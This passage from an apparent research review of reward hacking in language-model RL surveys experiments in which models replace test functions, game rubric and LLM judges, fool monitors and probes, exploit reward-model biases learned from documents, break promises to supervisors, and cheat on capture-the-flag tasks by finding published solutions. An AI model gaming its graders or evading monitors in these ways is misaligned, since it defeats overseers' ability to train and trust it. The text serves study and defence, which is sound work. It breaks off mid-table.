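*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reports that the best interventions brought performance close to that of a policy trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. In the first version of the environment, penalising every exploit kept the hacking rate near zero. Excluding exploits from training instead let the rate rise to 0.9%, because the policy kept replacing the test function in answers that were otherwise correct. Both methods used a perfect record of which answers were exploits.

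Another method, inoculation prompting, uses training prompts that describe the exploit as acceptable, in the hope that the policy won't use it once that instruction is removed. The results varied widely, and in some runs the policy learned the exploit almost completely.

Developers rarely have a perfect record of exploits, so Wong and colleagues tested two realistic monitors. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was a language model used as a judge. When they deducted points for every answer a monitor flagged, most runs still ended in hacking, and the resulting models solved far fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole.

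Simulated monitors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time, with errors at random, did at least as well as the realistic ones. To see how random errors affect the incentive, suppose that a monitor is right with probability $a$ and deducts 3 points from each answer it flags. An exploit then earns $3.5 - 3a$ on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability $s$ earns $0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a)$, because the monitor sometimes flags honest answers too. Honest work pays better if

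$$s > 2(1-a)$$

With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, honest attempts earn more reward on average than exploits only if the policy solves more than 20% of the problems. Qwen3-4B started at about that rate. By the time exploits usually spread, it was solving about 35%, so an honest attempt earned about 1.25 on average and an exploit 0.8. This calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are random. A policy can learn to produce the kinds of answers that a real monitor gets wrong, and exploits then earn much more than the monitor's initial accuracy would suggest.

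Khalifa and colleagues also compared countermeasures in Countdown-Code, using the model that had been most prone to rewriting its checker. Penalties and prompt changes each kept its exploit rate below 20%. The prompt changes worked faster, but the model kept getting better at solving the puzzles only with the penalties. Applying the penalties required knowing which rollouts were exploits.

### Rubrics and scoring rules

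Showing a policy its rubric can be legitimate, because the rubric describes what is wanted and using it should improve the work. A teacher who hands out the marking criteria before an essay wants the students to use them, and a model in real use often receives similar instructions.

A rubric for a medical question might include three criteria. "Explains when to seek urgent care" is an instruction that any doctor could receive in advance. "Identifies appendicitis as the likely cause" reveals the diagnosis, which the model is supposed to work out. "Includes a section on risk factors" is harmless as an instruction, but if the judge gives credit for the heading alone, a policy with this information can earn the points with an empty section.

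Depending on the rubric, a policy may gain reward from it by doing better work, copying an answer, or satisfying the wording without the substance. A designer can check for better work by asking whether the model would have the same information in real use, and whether an answer that fully used it would also earn the intended reward. The urgent-care criterion passes both tests. The appendicitis criterion fails the first, because a new patient doesn't arrive with a diagnosis. Knowing that an empty section earns credit fails the second.

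No published training experiment seems to compare a policy that is shown its rubric with one that never sees it. The nearest evidence comes from *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, in which Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote tasks that tempted a model to follow a request too literally. Some of these tasks included the scoring rule. In one, the model had to list potential political donors and was told that only the number of donors and their wealth would count. It could score well by adding rich people with no apparent interest in donating.

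In one experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models on these tasks with a grader that accepted both the intended solutions and technically correct exploits. All the models exploited the tasks more often afterwards. The researchers report no comparison without the stated scoring rules, so it isn't clear how much those rules contributed to the increase.

Hiding the rubric doesn't prevent exploitation, since a policy can learn from its scores what the rubric rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool a rubric judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training on medical rubrics raised the score while performance on criteria held out from training got worse. The trained policy wrote four times as much as before training.

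When two outside judge models compared the answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model's answers in about two-thirds of the pairs and the other in nearly all. However, both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, and they disagreed about science. Showing the model its rubric would probably help it find the weak criteria sooner, but the rubric has the same weaknesses whether or not the model sees it.

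### Facts about graders learned from documents

A policy can also learn about graders from ordinary text in its training data, such as research papers and blog posts. This is the least direct form of the leak. To exploit the leak without any hint in the prompt, the policy has to recall a general claim about graders, recognise that it applies to the current task, and act on it.

Hu and colleagues tested whether documents alone could change a model's behaviour. They generated two collections of synthetic documents that discussed reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it. One collection described Claude, Anthropic's language model, as always exploiting its reward, and Anthropic's training environments as vulnerable. The other described Claude as never exploiting its reward, and the environments as secure. They then continued training several models on one collection or the other.

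Before reading any of the documents, Haiku, a small Claude model, exploited 4.1% of the tasks that invited overly literal answers. The rate rose to 7.2% after the first collection, in which Claude exploits its reward, and fell to 2.9% after the second. The largest of the other models showed a similar pattern, but one mid-sized model didn't exploit tasks more often after the first collection, and the smallest didn't exploit them less often after the second.

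The documents about exploiting rewards had a tiny effect on a more serious exploit, replacing the test function. The researchers showed the models the code that would grade their programs, including comments that pointed out how to replace the function, but the baseline Haiku model tried to do so in only 0.02% of cases. After exposure to the documents, it tried in 0.09% and succeeded in 0.03%. Qwen3-4B was given only the function's name in the LeetCode environment, but it learned to replace the function routinely because doing so earned a reward. Knowing about a weakness seems to matter much less than being rewarded for using it.

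The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of information about graders. The documents described Claude's character as well as the weaknesses of its training environments, so the models may have been imitating the Claude in the documents. The collections were also large, at about 92 and 150 million tokens, which made these claims far more prominent than they would be in normal training data. After further, more realistic training, attempts to replace the test function returned to about zero, though some smaller effects on the other tasks remained.

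Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model more specific information and then rewarded the model for using some of it. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and penalising advice to see a doctor. Training a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents about these errors taught it what they were but barely changed how often it exploited them.

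The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with written examples and then with reinforcement learning. The simulated reward model used in reinforcement learning actually had those 47 errors, while the other five did not affect its scores. The researchers also removed any examples in which one of the five could have applied. The trained model still exploited the five held-out errors much more often than before, although it had never received a reward for doing so. Two other ways of choosing the five gave similar results.

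When Marks and colleagues skipped the documents but kept the rest of the training, the model showed much less of this behaviour. The most natural interpretation is that the model learned from the documents what reward models score highly, and learned from the later training to act on such information.

The trained model might instead have learned to follow any odd preference it had read about. To test this, the researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered error, such as a fondness for unnecessary code blocks. They then asked it about a different article. The trained model was more likely to adopt the preference when the article reporting it attributed it to reward models rather than to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The original model showed almost no such difference.

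A developer can't remove this kind of information by locking a folder or hiding a rubric, because it is already in the weights. Finding the relevant documents in the training data would also be difficult, since a paper about the weaknesses of reward models is useful to a model that helps with research. Marks and colleagues made the effect easier to produce by stating the errors explicitly and training the model to exploit nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues think more capable models might pick up such tendencies from ordinary pretraining data, but neither experiment tested this.

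## When a leak becomes a learned exploit

Closing a leak after a training run doesn't undo the damage, because the run has already changed the policy's weights. In a backtest, a leak inflates the measured result without changing the strategy, so correcting the data is enough to repair the result.

Not every leak changes the policy for the worse. Training turns a leak into a learned exploit only if four things are true:

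1. The policy sometimes uses the leak, since training can strengthen only what occurs in a rollout.
2. The grader rewards rollouts that use it.
3. Those rollouts earn more than the others in their group.
4. The update strengthens the use of the leak, as well as the particular answer it produced.

The argument can sound automatic, but researchers have found cases where each of these conditions fails.

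### One leaking rollout in a group of eight

Suppose that seven of eight rollouts earn the same reward $r$ and one uses a leak to earn $r + d$. The group's mean is $r + d/8$, so the leaking rollout is $7d/8$ above it and each of the others $d/8$ below. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8}\left[\left(\tfrac{7d}{8}\right)^2 + 7\left(\tfrac{d}{8}\right)^2\right]} = \frac{\sqrt{7}\,d}{8}$$

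GRPO divides by this standard deviation, which gives the leaking rollout an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.6, and each of the others about −0.4. The lead $d$ cancels out, so a leak that raises a judge's score from 0.70 to 0.71 gets the same advantage as one that turns a fail into a pass. Gupta and Joshi's version of the formula adds a small constant to the standard deviation, but this matters only if the lead is about as small as the constant. Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently, which makes the leaking rollout's advantage 2.47.

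A tiny lead has this effect only if the other rollouts tie. If honest scores vary by 0.1, a lead of 0.01 makes little difference. Ties are common on hard pass-or-fail tasks, where every honest attempt fails. On an easy task, five honest rollouts might pass along with the leaking one. All six then get the same advantage of about 0.6, so the leaking rollout is rewarded no more than the honest ones that passed.

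### Predicting which exploit comes first

Developers can measure two of the conditions before training: how often the starting policy produces an exploit, and how often the grader accepts it. Multiplying these two rates gives the exploit's exposure. If 2% of rollouts contain the exploit and the grader accepts half of those, the exposure is 1%, or about 2.6 rewarded exploits in a training step of 256 rollouts.

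In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether exposure predicts what a policy will learn. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems while a language model judged each answer against the correct one. They looked for 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. One of the judges, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%.

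Lyu and colleagues found only 19 of these worthless answers in 174,760 responses from the starting policy. They therefore fine-tuned the policy on its own correct solutions, with each worthless answer mixed in at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%. They made three versions and rotated the rates, so that an answer a judge often accepted was rare in one version and common in another. This let them separate the effects of the policy's habits from those of the judge's weaknesses.

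The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges, including three control runs without the added answers. Exploitation took hold in 12 runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the answer with the highest exposure. That answer was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs and the one the policy produced most often in only two, and in five runs it was neither.

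Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. According to the fitted curve, it begins after about 140 steps at an exposure of 2 and about 70 at an exposure of 4. This makes sense if a policy has to receive a certain number of rewards for an answer before it learns to exploit that answer. The exploited answers had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began. In the main runs, no policy began to exploit an answer with an exposure below 1.92.

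A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well it resisted exploitation. A fine-tuned version of one judge was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

In six later runs, the researchers added only two kinds of worthless answer, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that one answer had higher exposure, while the other was either accepted more often by the judge or produced more often by the policy. Exposure correctly predicted which answer the policy would exploit first in all six runs, and the researchers had recorded their predictions in advance. In four more runs, they programmed the reward to reject one kind of answer outright,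 and exposure predicted correctly in three. In two of these four runs, the blocked answer was the one the policy had originally exploited first. The policy exploited another answer instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Developers who patch one weakness at a time may therefore gain very little.

The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three fine-tuned versions of one small model. Exposure also adds less to predictions of whether the policy will exploit an answer at all. If one exploited and one unexploited answer are drawn at random, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the judge's acceptance rate alone. Exposure also describes only the start of training, and in several runs an answer that the judge accepted more often took over later.

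In these experiments, Lyu and colleagues tested wrong answers that a judge accepts, but not leaked answers. A grader accepts a leaked correct answer almost every time, so by extrapolation, exposure should depend almost entirely on how often the policy uses the leak.

### Exploits that policies rarely produce

Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation without the added answers. In one such run, the policy gave a known type of worthless answer only five times in 76,800 rollouts.

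Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) concludes the opposite, that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. The company, which provides computing and tools for training models, had Llama-3.2-1B write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a single word in each run. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories at the start and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100.

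The two results are consistent, because whether an exploit is too rare to be learned seems to depend on the length of the run. At its starting rate, "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times in the run's 12,800 rollouts, so training could reinforce it. An exploit that occurs once in a million rollouts would probably never have appeared. The rarest words are hard to rank by frequency, because their published rates match counts of one, two and three in 640 stories.

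Whether a policy finds a rare exploit also depends on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which ten runs differed only in their random seed. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that an environment is safe.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a long, mostly unsuccessful attempt to produce exploits. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem's description contained a hint that could in principle let a model work out the exploit. A second, secure grader measured how much of the reward was undeserved.

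EleutherAI mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried different training settings, different mixtures of exploits, and second attempts with feedback. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two graders' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even this gap overstates the exploitation, because much of it came from genuine but incorrect solutions that passed weak tests.

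EleutherAI suspects that the model family is part of the reason. After fine-tuning on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, used other kinds about 25% of the time without being told to. Qwen 3 32B did so less than 5% of the time. But in Wong and colleagues' LeetCode environment, another Qwen model, Qwen3-4B, went from almost never replacing the test function to replacing it in most of its answers. That environment had one exploit that worked on every problem, and the prompt named the function to replace. EleutherAI's 26 exploits would have had about 29 problems each if they were evenly spread, and the policy had to work out each exploit from a hint. This probably kept the exposure of every exploit low, and a reward for one did little to teach the others.

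Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed uncertainty about the grader by adding known weaknesses to it. Their environment, CHERRL, has one judge that scores a response against a rubric and a second that adds 0.5 if the response has a certain feature. They tested four features: particular words, a particular format, a blessing, and praise of the response itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on instruction-following prompts and on medical prompts, for eight settings in all.

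The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, beginning between step 68 and step 478. It never learned to exploit the bonus for the format on medical prompts or for the blessing on instruction-following prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover the bonus.

In the six other settings, the policy found a feature sooner if it tended to appear in good answers. The researchers measured this tendency with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in responses that did well on the rubric.

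| Prompts | Feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instruction-following | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instruction-following | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instruction-following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that training on the rubric reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, which makes it more common and easier to discover. But the odds ratio doesn't measure how common each feature was initially, so those differences could explain part of the pattern.

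Once exploitation had begun, the size of the bonus had little effect on its speed. The share of high-scoring responses with the rewarded format took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Wang and colleagues attribute the slow growth to the difficulty of the format, which Qwen3-4B produced correctly only 66% of the time even when asked for it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also have contributed, since it removes much of the effect of a larger bonus.

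### When exploits earn more than honest work

All 12 of Lyu and colleagues' runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None used the easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. The judges accepted worthless answers equally often on both, so the difference must come from what the other rollouts earned. If a judge accepts an exploit with probability $a$ and accepts a share $q$ of all the rollouts in the group, the exploit's average advantage is proportional to

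$$\frac{a - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

An exploit that works half the time has an average advantage of about 0.75 on problems where the judge accepts 20% of rollouts, and about −0.3 where it accepts 65%. Training therefore strengthens the exploit on the hard problems and weakens it on the easy ones. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, but that wouldn't change the sign of the advantage. Lyu and colleagues' two sets of problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

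Wu and Tang (2026, *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*) provide more direct evidence by changing how much reward the policy received for honest attempts. They trained two small open models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems and allowed the submitted code to replace the test function. Many rollouts did so from the first step. But the replacements contained real checks, which the policy's own programs failed, so these rollouts earned little reward. After about 10 steps, the policy had mostly switched to honest attempts.

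Those attempts rarely succeeded either. From about step 25, the policy went back to replacing the test function, now with print statements that checked nothing. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini exploited the tests in 99.9% of its answers to new problems and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%. The same sequence happened with five random seeds for each model. A developer who checked at step 15 would have seen exploit attempts falling and might have concluded that training was solving the problem.

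Wu and Tang then limited the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner the exploit returned. The loophole and the reward for using it were the same throughout, so the amount of reward from honest solutions must have made the difference. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to the exploit, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and did go back to it.

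Easy tasks don't protect against every exploit, though. In another Prime Intellect experiment, the model wrote short texts under rules such as a fixed number of sentences, and using the word "silver" earned a hidden bonus. The word appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps when the rules were almost impossible to satisfy, after 77 when they were moderately hard, and after 47 when the model satisfied them from the start. In the last case, the model had nothing left to gain from the rules, so only the bonus distinguished one rollout from another.

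In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a worthless answer could earn no more than a correct one. Easy tasks seem to help when an exploit replaces the work, as copying an answer does, but not when it earns extra reward. Prime Intellect's comparisons appear to rest on single runs, so the exact order of the steps may not be reliable.

A model can also become less inclined to use an exploit during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, with a checker that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. Rewarding the word "python" reduced Qwen3-1.7B-Base's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Accuracy also collapsed in two larger models from another family. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote the word during training and learned arithmetic normally.

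When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the policy didn't exploit the flaw. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low "conditional advantage", a measure of the true quality of responses containing the word. But Egashira and colleagues calculate that measure from the true scores, so it doesn't depend on how often the checker errs. A more likely reason is that honest answers came to earn more reward than the exploit. The starting policy solved only about 20% of the problems, so at first a word that worked half the time would have earned more. Honest accuracy soon passed 50%, and from then on using the word would have lowered the average reward. At an error rate of 80%, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse and then recovered after about 100 steps, which fits this explanation.

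The phrase "let me verify" is another example. It appeared in 5.9% of responses at the start, and the checker always accepted it. With 256 rollouts per step, its exposure was about 15, far above the level at which Lyu and colleagues' policies began to exploit their judges. Yet training made the phrase rarer, and the policy reached 89% accuracy. Exposure seems to help predict exploitation only when the task remains hard to solve honestly.

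### What the update strengthens

Egashira and colleagues found that a policy trained with the "python" checker learned to write what looked like a Python program and then make up the program's output, although it could have exploited the checker by adding the word to a normal solution. In one example, it gave −33.05 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. The update had strengthened the whole kind of response in which the word usually appears. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", which often opens an ordinary solution, the policy kept doing arithmetic and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

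The researchers saw the same contrast when they rewarded three-word phrases. The policy still solved about 68% of the problems when the phrase was "to the result", which occurs naturally in worked sums, but when it was "reason step by", the policy repeated the prompt over and over and solved 2%. So what a policy learns from an exploit depends on the behaviour that comes with it. When a rollout copies a leaked solution, that behaviour includes opening the file, which also works on the next task.

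When an exploit works on only one task, training on it teaches the model nothing it can use on other tasks. This is probably why *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), the study of weak MBPP tests mentioned earlier, found so little harm. Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 short programming problems, grading some copies with the original tests, about three per problem, and others with a stricter set of about 105. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the criteria before seeing the data.

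The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the stricter tests. On problems outside the training set, the policies trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The share of rewards that went to false positives stayed at about 15%. An audit found that nearly half of these false positives were definitely wrong programs. The rest included correct programs that faulty tests in the stricter set had rejected.

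Training sometimes favoured wrong programs. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so false positives received all the positive advantage. When false positives passed alongside correct programs, both got the same advantage, so those groups did not steer the policy towards the wrong ones. The wrong programs also had little in common. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Among programs that passed the weak tests, untrained models already made most of the recurring errors that Zhang checked at least as often as trained ones did.

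Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the models already made and didn't teach new ones. Two other model families gave similar results. The 800-step runs that found no growth in exploitation used only those two families. The runs are solid evidence for one family but could have missed a modest increase in the other. All the models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might find patterns in the tests that these did not.

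The MBPP result also involves weak tests but no leak, because the policy couldn't read the tests. A policy that could read them could look up the expected outputs on every problem, and training could reinforce that single habit.

That habit can begin by accident. In a follow-up, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of exploits and searched its reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 successful exploits had no such word in the reasoning before them. At a later checkpoint, the share was 16.7% of 192. The early exploits looked like ordinary attempts that happened to fool the grader, while the later ones looked deliberate. EleutherAI used fine-tuning because it was cheaper and more predictable than reinforcement learning. The model therefore learned by imitating exploits, and training it with rewards might not produce the same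 change.

### Which leaks are most likely to teach exploits

None of these experiments compares the four kinds of leak with one another, so any ranking of them is partly inference. Grader-internal information is probably the most likely to become a learned exploit, and it has the strongest evidence. On every task, the policy can see the leaked information, such as an answer in the prompt or the name of a test function it can replace. The same exploit reliably passes the grader each time, and on hard problems it earns far more reward than honest work. Policies have learned to exploit both of these leaks in controlled training runs. Facts about graders that a model has only read in documents are much less likely to become learned exploits, because models rarely act on them until training rewards them for it.

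Look-ahead bias ranks second, though in code repositories it should be nearly as dangerous as the first leak, because one command can turn a sure fail into a pass and the same command works on many tasks. In the Maco-RL run, policies used leftover code and earned rewards for it, but it is unclear how much training increased this behaviour. For forecasters that search the web, the risk is only inferred. Filters make the leak rare, and honest forecasts already earn most of the available reward. But when the honest forecasts in a group agree closely, even a small gain in reward produces a large advantage, because advantages are calculated relative to the group.

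Survivorship bias is harder to rank. Countdown-Code showed that when developers filter traces by their score, the exploits that survive make the policy more likely to cheat from the start. The policy still needs a faulty grader or another leak to exploit, however. By contrast, a set of questions that had to resolve "yes" seems to meet all four conditions, so it should teach an exploit very easily. It ranks third only because none of the studies described here tested that prediction in a training run.

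Backtest overfitting ranks last. A policy can earn rewards through luck or through gaps in one problem's tests, but neither teaches it anything it can reuse on other problems, and random errors in the reward mostly slow learning. The exception is a grader bias that recurs across many tasks, such as a judge scoring well-formatted answers higher. A policy that finds such a bias by trial and error has grader-internal information, so the leak belongs at the top of the ranking.

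## Whether the exploit spreads beyond the leaked task

A policy that has learned to copy code from a leftover build folder may behave normally on every task without such a folder, or it may begin to search each new workspace for something to copy. Both kinds of policy earn the same reward in the leaky environment, so a developer can't tell from the training reward which one they have.

### Three things a policy may learn

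Suppose a coding policy earned its rewards by copying finished code from a folder named build/lib. It may have learned any of the following:

- To use that particular leak. The policy checks build/lib and works honestly if it finds nothing there.
- To look for leaks. In a new environment, the policy reads the version history, opens test files or searches the web for a published solution, even if training never rewarded those actions.
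- To aim at whatever its grader rewards. The policy forms a belief about what the grader accepts and acts on it, whether or not anything has leaked.

Testing the policy on a new task with a different kind of leak shows whether it learned more than the original exploit. If it learned only about build/lib, it should use the new leak no more often than the model did before training.

A policy that hunts for leaks and a policy that aims at the reward would both use the new leak. To tell them apart, a researcher can remove every leak and convince the policy that its grader has some new preference, for example for code with single quotation marks. Of the two, only the policy that aims at the reward would then have a reason to change its punctuation. The supposed preference has to conflict with what users or developers want. Otherwise, a helpful policy might switch to single quotation marks because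 it assumes that users like them too.

The policy that wrote fake Python programs for a faulty arithmetic checker seems to have learned a single trick. EleutherAI's GPT-OSS 20B learned something broader, since it used kinds of exploit that were not in its fine-tuning examples. Marks and colleagues' model comes closest to aiming at the reward, since it exploited five reward-model errors that training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

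### Exploits on tasks outside the training set

Countdown-Code also tested its trained models on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and the harder LeetCode. The models exploited the tests in both, though less often on LeetCode. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the lower rate to exploits being more difficult to carry out on harder problems. But they measured exploits as a share of the answers that passed the visible tests, and harder problems also reduce the number of honest passes, which should raise that share. The exploiting still carried over from number puzzles to ordinary programming. The models could see the checks in both settings, so this is weaker evidence that they had learned to look for other kinds of leak.

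The Maco-RL models that Zhang and colleagues trained also exploited leaks during evaluation. On the FeatureBench benchmark, one model recovered the target code from a parallel source directory. This doesn't show that the behaviour spread from training, because a capable coding agent may search a project for existing code without any training on leaks.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested whether training on one exploit leads to a very different one. Training a model to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. The two exploits use different kinds of leak, so a single learned trick can't explain these increases. The model could have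 learned to pursue reward in general, or it may just have lost good habits in general. The study's detectors also transferred poorly to and from code gaming, scoring 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This is some evidence that the two behaviours look different inside the model.

A dataset of 8,993 tasks in the forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* comes closer to separating these explanations. Each prompt states how the reward is calculated and gives enough information to tell whether an exploit can succeed. A model that aims at the reward should hold back when an exploit would fail, while a model with an indiscriminate habit should try anyway. After fine-tuning on exploits that did only minor harm, the model also exploited tasks with more serious harm much more often. However, human reviewers found that 88% of the exploitable tasks worked as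 intended but only 64% of the others did, so the data are least reliable for the tasks that would best separate the two explanations.

The effects may even extend to situations without a grader. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on something narrow. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites experiments in which training on open reward hacking made models more likely to misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. Inoculation prompting can reduce this effect by making the rewarded behaviour conflict less with the instructions, but it can still have unwanted effects elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts, which makes good behaviour on ordinary prompts weak evidence that a remedy worked.

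### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4.

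A prompt like this doesn't always work as a test. A capable model may recognise the stated preference as a trap and choose whatever it thinks the real evaluator wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore put the belief into the model's weights by training it on made-up news articles, memos and academic papers. They train two copies of the same model. In the documents for one copy, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$, such as list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python), and another party $D$, such as users, prefers ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy reverse the two preferences. Both copies then solve the same tasks, and the measure is

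$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is the share of programs with the feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. For averages across tasks, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The documents describe only what each party rewards, not how AI models respond, so a copy can't just imitate a model it has read about. Hu and colleagues' documents described a reward-hacking Claude, which a model trained on them could have imitated.

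To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other evaluations, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect that this version had learned its role poorly, and the original model already favoured the grader. Comparisons between versions of a model are therefore more trustworthy than the size of any one gap.

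They then compared four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed little, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints just absorbed the documents better. The growth was clear on the short Python tasks and one other main evaluation, but results were mixed on two more.

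A further test replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed for its task. One set of documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set swapped the two goals.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
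|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task didn't make it less honest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An ordinary honesty test could miss this, because a model that keeps its promises only when it expects a reward for doing so would pass.

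The strongest link to exploits comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained to reward-hack. On short Python tasks, the average gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacking version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues note in their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that Redwood also thought Kimi had absorbed the hacking less strongly. Choosing a comprehension over a loop doesn't involve a leak, so the training seems to have taught more than a search for leaks.

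The o3 results are harder to connect to leaks because the comparison has no matching run with the leaks removed. A policy can learn to follow its grader even when the grader is always right, since predicting what the grader will reward still earns full reward. Repairing every leak might therefore slow the growth of reward-seeking without stopping it.

### How often released models cheat

Audits of released models usually observe whether a model takes a shortcut, but don't control what it believes about the grader. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from seven companies for Dreadnode, an AI security company. They used 23 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string. The models could search the web, where people had published solutions to the challenges.

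Models cheated in 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) when the prompt gave no instruction about cheating, and they tried to cheat on 33.0% of all tasks. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges, only two of them without cheating. Nearly all the cheating was looking for solutions online, which the prompt hadn't forbidden. Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the task allows, so these figures partly measure how the models interpreted an unstated rule.

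A second prompt forbade searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test infrastructure. A third listed the forbidden actions, stated that the evaluation was monitored and warned of automatic failure.

| Prompt | Tasks with attempted cheating | Tasks solved cleanly | Cases of web cheating | Cases of infrastructure probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 26.1% | 161 | 15 |
| Rule | 18.6% | 36.0% | 76 | 29 |
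| Rule with threat | 8.5% | 34.4% | 25 | 20 |

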